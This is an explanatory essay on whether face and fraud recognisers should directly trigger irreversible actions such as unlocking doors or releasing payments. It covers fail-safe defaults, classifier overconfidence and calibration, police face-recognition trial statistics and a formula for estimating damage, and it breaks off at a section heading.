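# When an AI recogniser should control an irreversible action and when it should only advise: damage limits and fallbacks that work without the model

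## The recogniser, the action and the ways to connect them

A recogniser is a learned classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph or a card transaction and returns a label with a score. Its developers fit it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use recognisers to detect fraudulent payments, and building managers use them to admit staff. Whoever installs a recogniser has to decide how directly its output controls the action that follows. The output can trigger the action automatically, or it can go to a guard, a clerk or a simple written rule that determines what to do.

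The choice matters most for consequential actions, where wrongly acting or wrongly refusing to act does real harm. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, similarly separates medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a wrong prediction can change someone's life, from tasks such as choosing how far to compress a video stream, where an error reduces picture quality. Unlocking an office at night and releasing a customer's savings belong in the first group.

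The first example is a staff entrance with a camera and a face recogniser. In the inline arrangement, the recogniser controls the lock, so a match releases it and anything else leaves it shut. In the advisory arrangement, employees open the door with a badge, and a reader checks the badge number against a list. The recogniser only puts a note on the guard's screen when the face and the badge photograph seem to disagree. The camera, software and error rate are the same in both arrangements, but the errors have different effects. A stranger whom the recogniser mistakes for an employee can walk through the inline door, but still needs a badge to open the other. An employee whom it fails to recognise is locked out at the inline door, whereas at the badge door she gets in and the guard sees a note. The badge door also keeps working if the recognition server crashes.

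The payment works the same way. A customer sends €4,000 to a payee she has never paid, and a fraud recogniser scores the transfer. If the recogniser is inline, the bank's system releases or refuses the money based on that score. If it is beside, a fixed rule decides, such as requiring a confirmation call for any transfer above €1,000 to a new payee, and the score is used only to sort the clerk's list of calls. The rule still applies to a fraud that the recogniser misses. However, the calls take time and staff, and a €900 fraud that the recogniser would have caught now goes through because the rule depends only on the payee and the amount.

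### Scores, thresholds and two errors

Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that runs public tests of face recognition, explains how faces are matched in his 2026 talk *Face Recognition*. The software finds the face in the new photograph, aligns it and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares that template with the one from the enrolment photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, T, the system classifies the two faces as the same person. The system's owner chooses T as a matter of policy.

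A score can be interpreted only against the threshold for the algorithm that produced it. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken some years apart, through several algorithms. Idemia's returned 6803.72 and Paravision's returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, at a level that fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would reach. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's.

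Two error rates follow from the choice of T, where s is the score:

- False match rate: the share of comparisons between different people in which s ≥ T.
- False non-match rate: the share of comparisons of a person with himself or herself in which s < T.

At the door, a false match is a false accept, since the recogniser approves someone it should have refused. A false non-match is a false reject. Adjusting the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, because the scores of employees and strangers overlap: an employee in bad light can score lower than a stranger who resembles her. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 employees and 1,000 strangers try the door, and at one threshold two strangers get in and ten employees are refused. If the threshold is raised until no stranger gets in, perhaps sixty employees are refused, because those who scored just above the old threshold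 now fall below the new one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that a very high threshold drives false matches towards zero and false non-matches towards 100%. A better algorithm can reduce both errors by separating the two groups' scores.

Fraud scores usually run the other way, with a high score indicating suspicion. A false accept is then a fraudulent transaction that scores below the blocking threshold, and raising the threshold lets more fraud through but blocks fewer honest customers. A false alert occurs when the recogniser flags a harmless person, object or transaction as a threat. If the flag only blocks a payment, the false alert is equivalent to a false reject, but if it sends armed police, it does far more harm than a refusal.

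### From acting to annotating

Inline and beside are the ends of a range. Hulten's *Modes of Intelligent Interaction* (2018) lists the ways a learned model can interact with its user: automating an action, prompting the user to take one, organising information, annotating it, and hybrids of these. Kästner's textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* merges organising with annotating and compares the resulting three modes by how forcefully each intervenes.

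Automating means acting on the prediction without asking anyone. Kästner recommends this where confidence in the predictions is high, where mistakes do little harm, or where something else limits the damage. It is fast, but it gives nobody the chance to check. Prompting means asking a person to accept or decline, as when a bank asks a cardholder whether she made a recent purchase. Prompts suit uncertain predictions and serious mistakes, provided the prompts are rare, since people start to dismiss frequent ones without reading them. Annotating means showing the prediction without requiring a response. For example, a safety system might highlight passengers standing near the doors in a train operator's camera feed. Annotation can work even when the model is often wrong, or when it is unclear what anyone should do about its prediction.

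A hold is a middle option between automating and prompting. The system still acts by itself, but a delay between its decision and the point where the action becomes irreversible gives someone time to object. Holds work well for payments, which pass through several stages before they can no longer be reversed. They mostly do not work for doors, because relocking a door after a stranger has entered achieves nothing unless the building has a second door further in.

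| Connection | At the door | At the payment | If the recogniser stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate | A match releases the lock | A low fraud score releases the money | The system needs a default |
| Hold | A match opens an outer door; an inner door follows after a delay | The money leaves after a set interval | The system needs a default, but staff have time to step in |
| Prompt | A guard confirms each match | A clerk or the customer confirms the transfer | The person decides, given other evidence to decide on |
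| Annotate | A badge opens the door; the guard sees a note | A fixed rule decides; the score sorts the list | The decision goes ahead as usual |

One recogniser can occupy several rows of this table. Stripe, which processes card payments for online sellers, offers a fraud recogniser named Radar. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes an arrangement in which payments with low scores pass automatically, those above a set threshold are refused, and those in the middle go to a human reviewer or prompt an extra identity check. The recogniser is inline at both ends of its scale and closer to advisory in between. Radar itself allows payments of "elevated" risk by default, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, and sellers on some plans can examine them in a review queue. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* also includes an option to send payments to review and automatically pause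 payouts, which is a hold. Several of the example rules there need no model, such as blocking any card issued outside the seller's country. These vendor pages show what sellers can configure, but not how well it works.

The same split exists in face searches, where the software compares one photograph with a whole gallery. In the mode Grother calls "lights out", the system itself concludes that it has found the person. In the mode he calls "investigation", it returns a ranked list for a human to review. In his example, the top candidate scores 3.142 and the runner-up 2.998. A reviewer who takes up to eight candidates sees both faces, but with a threshold of 3.0 the reviewer sees only the first. A threshold can therefore limit what the reviewer considers even when the system only advises.

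When a person is in the chain, the recogniser is advisory only if that person could decide with it switched off. A guard at the entrance who has a list of names and can see the visitor's badge could do this. A guard in a distant control room who sees only the words "match, 97%" above a button has nothing else to go on, so the recogniser is still inline even though a person presses the button.

### Open, closed and stale

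Any inline recogniser needs a default for when no usable answer arrives. It can fail open, which lets the action through, fail closed, which blocks it, or fail stale, which continues with the last version known to be good.

Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, has adopted all three. After two global outages in late 2025, its engineers reviewed each of their systems, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the resulting order of preference for the classifier that tells bots from human visitors. If a new configuration is unreadable, the system keeps the old one. If the old one is missing, the system lets traffic pass unfiltered, because Cloudflare judges an unprotected website to be much better than an unreachable one. A bank vault, by contrast, should presumably stay locked. Failing stale is risky at a staff entrance, because yesterday's list of employees would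 still admit someone dismissed this morning.

The harmless default depends on the action, and engineers sometimes get it wrong on the first attempt. In Kästner's example of an automated train, a crash in the software that reads the door sensor could lead to the door closing on a passenger. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends a redesign in which the door cannot close while that software is unresponsive, so that a software failure delays the train instead of injuring someone.

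A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it releases when the power goes out. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that both terms typically describe the outside of the door, and that most products of either type let people leave freely. A fail-secure lock therefore usually doesn't trap people in a burning building, although newcomers often misread the name that way. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* describes how this works with a common device called an electric strike, which sits in the door frame. Its spring-loaded keeper holds the latch against anyone pulling from outside, while the inside lever draws the latch back mechanically, without relying on the strike.

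So the same door should fail open for people leaving and usually fail closed for people entering. iDigHardware calls it a common misconception that every exit door must have fail-safe hardware, and reports that fail-secure hardware is much more common where the lock controls entry only. Greene objects that a fail-safe entrance lets anyone in during every power cut, which can endanger the occupants. Stairwells are an exception. People on an office floor can always go out into the stair, but the lock normally keeps people in the stair from coming back onto the floor. In a fire or a power failure, that lock has to release so that people can escape a smoke-filled stair.

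"Fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe what a lock does when it loses electrical power, but the recogniser often fails while the power is still on. If the recognition server crashes and the building still has power, a fail-safe lock stays energised and therefore locked. A fail-secure lock also stays locked, because it receives no signal to release. The fail-safe lock will open in this case only if an installer has programmed the door controller to release it when the recogniser fails.

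### Outages and silent errors

All of these defaults need a trigger that detects when the power is off, the server has not replied or a file will not load. A single fault at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows what happens with and without one.

Cloudflare's bot classifier scores every request that crosses its network, and customers write rules that use the score to block bots. That morning, a change to database permissions filled the classifier's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file grew past a built-in limit of 200 features, the traits the model uses to make its prediction, although the model normally used about 60. At the time, the company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one (Cloudflare, 2025). The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, an automated test detected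 the problem at 11:31, and people were investigating a minute later. But the alarm did not identify the cause, and most traffic was not flowing again until 14:30, partly because the investigators at first suspected an attack.

The old version kept running without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on that version who had the recogniser inline, with rules that blocked bots by score, would have turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. Those who had it beside the action, with rules that did not use the score, saw no impact.

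Cloudflare says its new default would now handle the same faulty file, and this seems right for the crash. But the default responds only to data that the system cannot read, so a file that loaded cleanly and then produced wrong scores would not trigger it. The gradual rollout and live monitoring that Cloudflare introduced alongside it might catch such a file, if the wrong scores affected something that the monitoring measures.

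Even an outage goes unnoticed unless someone has arranged to check for it. In August 2025 German banks stopped a mass of suspicious direct debits from PayPal. BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* cites a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that PayPal's fraud filter had failed and that unchecked debits had gone out to the banks alongside legitimate ones. The newspaper put the blocked sum at around €10 billion. A banking source quoted in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* would only put it between hundreds of millions and billions, and PayPal confirmed only a temporary service interruption. Neither article says whether the filter was a learned model. If the newspaper was right, the filter failed open, by design or by accident, and payments kept going through unchecked until the banks raised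 the alarm. Business Recorder reported that the disruption began late the week before and that the banks halted the payments on the Monday.

PayPal's engineers could have built an alarm for a filter that stops filtering, but a confidently wrong answer, one that scores high enough to pass the threshold for action, gives no comparable signal. Suppose the recogniser scores a stranger at the staff entrance above T as an employee, and the lock releases. The power is on, the server has replied in time, and the log shows an ordinary arrival. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that checking the answer directly is hard because anyone who could easily tell that a prediction was wrong might not have needed the prediction. Detection usually has to rely on indirect signs, such as an independent sensor or the user's reaction, and at a door or in a payment system that reaction may well come after the harm.

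Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, use the term "safe fail" for systems that remain safe when they fail, such as electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train. They present the reject option as the equivalent for a classifier. When its confidence is low, the recogniser declines to answer and a person takes the case. This helps with doubtful faces and borderline payments if there is time for a person to look. They note that when decisions take milliseconds, only an automatic stop works. But the reject option is usually triggered by a low score, so it would usually miss the stranger at the staff entrance, whose score is high. Varshney and Alemzadeh also warn that a classifier's apparent confidence means little for inputs unlike those it learned from.

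An outage can trigger a default that limits the harm, but a confident error can't. Protection against a confident error must already be in place and must work while everyone believes that all is well, which is why placement matters so much. The badge reader provides this protection because it requires a badge from the stranger whether or not anyone suspects that the recogniser is wrong.

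## Why a recogniser can be wrong with high confidence

The stranger who opens the inline door has a score above T, and so does almost every employee who uses it. The recogniser calculates this score arithmetically, and the result can be near 1 even for an input quite unlike anything in the training data.

### From raw outputs to a score

Many recognisers are neural networks that choose among a fixed set of labels. The last layer of the network produces one number per label, the raw output, which can be of any size. A function called softmax then turns the raw outputs into shares that add up to 1:

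share of label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw output for label k, K is the number of labels and e is about 2.718. The recogniser returns the label with the largest share, and that share is its score.

Suppose a bank's recogniser has the labels "ordinary", "stolen card" and "scam", and gives a transfer raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so "ordinary" gets a score of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. If the raw outputs were twice as large, at 8, 2 and 0, the score would be 0.997. The labels rank in the same order both times, but a system that releases money at a score of 0.95 or higher would stop the transfer in the first case and release it in the second.

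Softmax scores each label only relative to the others. It has no option for "unlike anything seen before", so it still divides the whole score for a new kind of fraud among the three labels. If the raw output for "ordinary" is six or seven points above the other two, that label's score will be above 0.99.

The face recogniser at the staff entrance compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Training determines which features of a face the template records, so two people who differ mainly in features it leaves out will have similar templates and a high score. The score is also not a probability, because each algorithm has its own scale.

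### Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, always have inputs far from their training data that they classify with high confidence. A ReLU network consists of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. These units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

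The proof multiplies almost any input by larger and larger numbers. Beyond some point the input stays in one outer region, where each raw output changes at a steady rate. Unless two labels have identical weights there, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network, one output's lead over the others keeps growing. If the bank's three outputs started at 4, 1 and 0 and grew in proportion to the input, the top score would rise from 0.94 to 0.997 when the input doubled and to 0.9999 when it tripled. The top score approaches 1 as the input moves further from the training data.

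The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. They therefore tested networks trained on four image collections. They multiplied random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. The amount of a transfer has no natural maximum, so the theorem may apply more directly to payments than to images of faces, unless the bank's software caps or rescales the amounts.

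High scores on unfamiliar inputs also occur without any multiplying. Hein and colleagues trained one network to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its score averaged 0.95 on new photographs of those ten kinds. It averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which every possible answer was wrong, and 0.83 on random noise.

Retraining can partly fix this. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the networks' training data and penalised confident answers on those images or slightly altered versions of them. The average score on house numbers fell to 0.26, and the error rate on the original task barely changed. However, the average stayed at 0.76 on photographs from a related collection with different labels. A stranger's face resembles the training data far more than a house number does, so such retraining would probably help little at the staff entrance.

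### Calibration

Scores can also be too high on familiar inputs. A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 80 of every 100 answers scored 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the mismatch in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* using the expected calibration error. They grouped answers with similar scores, took the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size.

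For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 answers have an average score of 0.99 and 97% of them are right, while the other 200 average 0.70 and 60% are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, or 3.6%. An average like this can hide a problem in the group that matters, so if the system acts only on scores near 0.99, the owner needs to know the gap in that group.

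Guo and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On a collection of images with 100 labels, it was 4.85% for an old five-layer network and 16.53% for a 110-layer one. The larger network was right more often, but its confidence scores exceeded its accuracy by much more. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had calibration errors between 4% and 10%.

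"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" offers an explanation, though it does not claim to have proved the cause. Training minimises a loss that depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the loss can still fall if those probabilities move closer to 1. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose.

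Temperature scaling corrects most of this overconfidence with little computation. After training, the developer divides every raw output by one number, the temperature, chosen using examples set aside for this. With a temperature of 2, the transfer's raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its score drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The method reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

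Temperature scaling doesn't change which label has the largest share, so a wrong answer remains wrong. With only two labels, it also leaves all the cases in the same order, so a bank that adjusted its threshold to match would release exactly the same transfers as before. The bank does gain a number it can interpret. Even with perfect calibration, though, the recogniser should be wrong about 100 of every 10,000 transfers it scores at 0.99.

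Temperature scaling also assumes that future cases resemble the examples used to choose the temperature. A new kind of fraud breaks that assumption. Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling does not help to detect the inputs covered by their theorem, which lie far from the training data.

Both sets of measurements come from networks built in 2017 and 2018, so they are a poor guide to the size of the error in a product bought today. The product's owner would have to measure its calibration on their own cases. The same applies to a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images in words) used as a recogniser.

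### What the reject option lets through

The reject option sends every case that scores below a set minimum to a person. In an invented example, a bank's recogniser handles 10,000 transfers and mislabels 200. Of those 200, 150 score below the minimum and go to a clerk, along with 850 correctly labelled transfers. A careful clerk corrects the 150, but the other 50 errors go through without review because their scores are high enough to pass. Raising the minimum would catch some of the 50 and give the clerk more work, but the remaining errors would have even higher scores.

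A reject option, which withholds a classifier's decision in doubtful cases, works well if errors tend to have low scores, and Varshney explains when that is likely. The usual reject option treats inputs as doubtful when they fall near the decision boundary that separates the classes. This makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the zone where the two classes overlap. Where there are few or no examples, the position of the boundary depends on assumptions built into the learning method. Distance from it is then "fairly meaningless", and Varshney advises against using it to trigger the reject option. He recommends always sending cases with a rare combination of features to a person.

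Hein and colleagues set a minimum confidence score for the network that sorted photographs of animals and vehicles, so that 95% of such photographs passed. At that score, 78% of the house-number photographs also passed.

An alternative is to check the input before trusting the answer. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compared several ways of withholding doubtful answers. In one test, the classifier had to label records of network traffic as normal or as an attack. They removed three types of attack from the training data but left them in the test data, where these unfamiliar attacks made up 20% of the cases. A bank faces a similar problem when a new kind of fraud appears.

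| Classifier and check | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no check | 12.33% | none |
| Random forest, minimum score 0.8 | 12.31% | 0.12% |
| Random forest, minimum fitted to its own scores | 3.90% | 9.71% |
| Random forest, input check | 2.38% | 23.14% |
| Logistic regression, no check | 24.47% | none |
| Logistic regression, minimum score 0.8 | 1.70% | 62.12% |

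Hein's theorem does not cover random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, or logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, because neither is a ReLU network. Even so, almost all of the random forest's errors scored above 0.8. When 0.8 was the minimum score for giving an answer, logistic regression withheld most of its answers. A threshold like 0.8 therefore means little without knowing how the particular classifier's scores are distributed.

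The fitted minimum did much better here. Zoppi and colleagues chose it so that 15% of a separate set of cases scored below it. But the better method depends on the data. On another dataset, of air and oil leaks in a control system, the fitted minimum only reduced the random forest's errors from 12.57% to 11.44%, whereas the input check reduced them to 0.12%.

The input check was a small classifier that judged whether each case resembled the training data. In the network traffic test, only 43% of the answers it withheld were wrong, so a person reviewing them would have seen more right answers than wrong ones. The check may also do worse in practice. The one in the table was a decision tree, which normally has to learn from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a bank has no examples of a type of fraud that hasn't happened yet.

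Deliberate deception is even harder to detect from the confidence score, because an attacker can produce a high score as well as a wrong label. When Hein and colleagues altered genuine test images to mislead ordinarily trained networks, the average score was at least 0.999 in all four image collections. A minimum score that accepted 95% of the unaltered images also accepted at least 99% of the altered ones. These were digital images altered in a laboratory by people with full access to the network, so the figures do not show how often someone could deceive a camera at a door.

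### Errors that repeat

An error rate is an average over many cases, and repeated attempts by the same person are not independent. The same photograph run through the same software normally produces the same score, and a new photograph of the same face produces a similar one. If attempts were independent, a stranger with a one in 1,000 chance of matching on each would have about a 1% chance of getting in over ten attempts. Because the scores are similar each time, a few strangers will instead succeed nearly every time, and most will fail all ten times.

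Identical twins are the clearest case of a recogniser being confidently wrong. *Benchmarking human face similarity using identical twins* describes twins and unrelated look-alikes as the hardest pairs for face recognition. NIST evaluates twins separately from its general tests, and *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) covers telling twins apart by comparing two photographs. An employee's twin may well match at the staff entrance every morning, even if the data sheet lists a low average false match rate. A second camera running the same recogniser would add little protection because it would probably make the same mistake.

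False rejects also repeat for the same people. Suppose the inline door wrongly refuses 1% of entries, and 1,000 employees each enter once a day for 250 days, which makes 2,500 refusals a year. Spread evenly, that is two or three per employee, a minor nuisance. If they all fall on the same ten people, those ten can never use the door. The average is 1% in both cases, so the operator can only tell them apart by counting refusals per person.

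In a payment system, a fraud that passes once at a high score is likely to pass again if the details are similar, and the criminal has good reason to repeat it. Faults in the system around the recogniser can produce even larger clusters of errors. At Cloudflare, one bad file caused the old software to give every request the same wrong score.

### Large galleries and uneven error rates

The badge door needs only one comparison per visitor. The inline door has no badge to tell it whom to expect, so it has to compare each face with everyone enrolled, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If f is the false match rate for one comparison, the chance that a stranger does not match a given employee is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching none of N employees is (1 − f)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is:

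1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million and 10,000 people enrolled, this is about 1%, so the door would admit about one in every hundred strangers who tried it. With a million people enrolled, the chance would be 63%. NIST's report on such searches therefore gives the false positive rate as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. An owner can raise the threshold as more people enrol, but the door then refuses more employees. If visitors first show a badge, and the recogniser compares the face only with the photograph on record for that badge, N falls to 1.

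The comparisons are not really independent, for the same reasons that errors repeat. For the same average f, a few strangers who resemble several people in the gallery account for many of the false matches, and other strangers have almost none. The formula therefore overstates how many strangers would get in and greatly understates the chance that a stranger with look-alikes would.

The rate f also differs between groups of people. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reproduces NIST's announcement that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. The differences depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. Two organisations draw opposite conclusions from NIST's testing. In *WA police facial recognition*, the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia describes the algorithms as regularly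 biased, with more false matches for women, younger people and people with darker skin. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the trade body Security Industry Association stresses that the differences are small and the error rates low in absolute terms. It adds that the widely quoted error rate of nearly 35% for Black women came from software that guesses a person's gender, not from software that recognises faces.

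Both readings can be correct, because two groups can both have low error rates even when one rate is many times the other. The ratio matters more as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million for one group and ten times higher for another. Both risks are negligible in a single comparison with a badge photograph, but in a search of 10,000 people from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is 1% for the first group and 9.5% for the second.

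Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that a British test of a system from the Japanese company NEC found more false positives at lower thresholds. The test also found slight differences between groups, but none were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. However, a high threshold leaves few false matches to compare, so a test of modest size could miss a real difference.

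### Wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared the faces of passers-by with an alert list, and officers reviewed each alert before acting on it. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The incorrect alerts were 3.1% of all alerts, but the police divide them by the number of faces scanned and present the result, 0.00065%, as a sign of high accuracy.

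The table compares these totals with the three-month figures in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* and with two British deployments. The Essex numbers come from Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight Digital Barriers*, and the Cardiff numbers come from the same outlet's article on police in Wales.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert |
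|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Cardiff, 2017 | not given | 2,632 | 2,554 | not given | 97% |

The rate per face is a fair estimate of how likely the cameras are to flag a shopper who is not on the list. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert instead, because it estimates how likely the alert is to be wrong. The rate per face is also easy to make look good, since it would be zero for a camera that never raised an alert.

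The rate per alert depends heavily on how many listed people walk past. For every million faces, the cameras in Western Australia produced about 205 correct alerts and 6.5 wrong ones. If the police moved the same system to a place where only one passer-by in a million is on the list, the rate per face would still be about 6.5 wrong alerts per million (0.00065%). But there would be at most one correct alert per million faces, so roughly 87% of the alerts would be wrong. This base-rate effect applies to any search for something rare, including fraud among ordinary payments. It may account for part of the gap between Cardiff and Perth, although the software, lists and thresholds probably differed too.

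Operators can adjust the match threshold to suit the setting. Rob Watts of Corsight AI, which supplied the Essex software, told Biometric Update that a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only when the match is very certain, because its guards would otherwise get too many false alerts. He said police hunting an armed murderer would look at much weaker matches. At the Western Australian rate, 40 million visits would produce about 260 false alerts a year.

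Labels for these rates also cause confusion. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls 0.00065% a "false match rate", but that term means a rate per comparison, and 0.00065% is the rate per face scanned. The system compares each face with everyone on a list, which Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts at around 4,000 people. That would mean about 5.5 billion comparisons, with one wrong alert for every 600 million or so. AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* gives 8,000 people, which would halve the rate per comparison. Someone who used 0.00065% as f in the gallery formula, with 4,000 people listed, would expect about 35,000 wrong alerts instead of nine.

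Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposes a different measure, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He argues that the error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. That would be a useful measure of the policing but a poor measure of the recogniser, because a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly.

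More seriously, the police totals omit the number of listed people who walked past without triggering an alert. The police say they chose a conservative threshold to limit wrong alerts, but such a threshold normally makes the system miss more people. The nine wrong alerts can therefore be used to estimate only one of the recogniser's two error rates, and even that estimate is uncertain because the count is so small.

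Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers spoke to each of the nine people and arrested none of them. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. If each alert had automatically sent armed officers, nine of the 292 dispatches would have been to people the system had misidentified.

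## Estimating and limiting the damage from a wrong decision

Nine mistaken dispatches in the Western Australian trial would have come one at a time over four months. A fault in a recogniser that controls many actions can instead cause hundreds of wrong decisions before anyone stops it. The total harm that one fault does before then is its blast radius. An owner can estimate it in advance by multiplying four numbers:

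blast radius = actions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops the fault × unrecoverable loss per wrong action

### Changing one term at a time

In an invented example, a bank's recogniser releases 2,000 transfers an hour. After a fault, 1% of them, or 20 an hour, are frauds of €1,000 each. Staff need ten hours to find the fault and stop it, so 200 frauds go through. The bank gets back 20% of the money, so it loses €800 per fraud, or €160,000 in total.

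| Change | Actions per hour | Share wrong | Hours | Loss per wrong action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | €800 | €160,000 |
| Bank recovers 40% instead of 20% | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | €600 | €120,000 |
| Rate cap of 1,000 transfers an hour | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | €800 | €80,000 |
| Recogniser makes half as many errors | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | €800 | €80,000 |
| Amount cap of €500 per transfer | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | €400 | €80,000 |
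| Alarm that gets the fault stopped in an hour | 2,000 | 1% | 1 | €800 | €16,000 |

Halving any term halves the damage, so the most useful control is the one that can reduce its term the most with acceptable drawbacks. Here that is faster detection, because a good alarm could plausibly cut detection time from ten hours to one, whereas halving a recogniser's errors may take months of work. The rate cap prevents as much damage as the better recogniser, but it leaves 1,000 customers an hour waiting, about 990 of them honest.

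The share of wrong decisions is the hardest term to estimate, because it has to reflect how the recogniser performs during the fault, not on an ordinary day. At Cloudflare, one bad file gave every request on the old software the same wrong score. If a fraud filter fails open, the share rises to the proportion of attempted transfers that are fraudulent. UK Finance (2026), the trade association of British banks, reports that its members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised payment fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to take. That averages about £4.6 million a day, so losses would rise by roughly that amount if all those controls failed open for a day, and by more once criminals noticed.

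The formula also applies to wrong refusals. If the fault blocks every transfer and each honest customer loses a hypothetical €5 in time and late fees, the same ten hours cost 2,000 × 0.99 × 10 × €5, or €99,000. Blocking transfers by default when the system fails can therefore cost nearly as much as the fraud it prevents.

### Detecting an error before the action is final

The unrecoverable loss depends on how many wrong actions become final before someone detects the error. A hold reduces that number by delaying each action. If the bank waits four hours before sending each transfer, it can still cancel everything the recogniser approved in the four hours before someone stopped the fault. Only the first six hours of errors get through, and the loss falls from €160,000 to €96,000. With a hold of h hours and t hours until someone stops the fault, the "hours" term becomes t − h, or zero if the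 hold is longer. A four-hour hold and a one-hour alarm reduce the loss to nothing, provided staff can pick out the bad transfers or cancel the whole batch.

*Planning for Mistakes* recommends making actions reversible wherever possible, for example by letting people appeal an automated block. Card payments, instant transfers and opened doors differ greatly in how far they can be made reversible.

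A cardholder who finds a payment she did not make can usually dispute it through her bank, and the card network's chargeback process can take the money back from the seller's bank. The payment stays reversible long enough for her to notice it on a monthly statement. But the reversal does not undo the whole loss, because a seller who has already shipped the goods loses both the goods and the money.

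An instant transfer becomes final almost at once. Britain's Faster Payments system moves money between banks in near real time, and a criminal can pass it on through further accounts before the victim notices. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that in the first year of new refund rules, sending banks recovered some or all of the money in 28% of reimbursable claims, and only 16% of the total value. These claims involved authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal deceives a customer into sending money. The PSR (2021) noted that people also failed to recover a significant number of payments they had sent to the wrong account by accident.

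Some victims take far longer to notice a scam than any bank could hold a payment. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, gave Frontier Economics data on 594 investment scams, which suggest that people may take as long as 18 months on average to report one. British victims must notify their bank within 13 months of the payment to qualify for a mandatory refund, so many of these victims would miss that deadline too. Refundee's clients may not be typical, but 18 months is so much longer than four hours that this hardly matters.

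When a door wrongly opens for a stranger, there are only a few seconds to stop him from entering. Once he is inside, a guard can look for him and make him leave, but nobody can reverse a theft or an assault. Detecting the mistake after he enters still limits how long he stays and can stop the next stranger.

### One model for 500 doors

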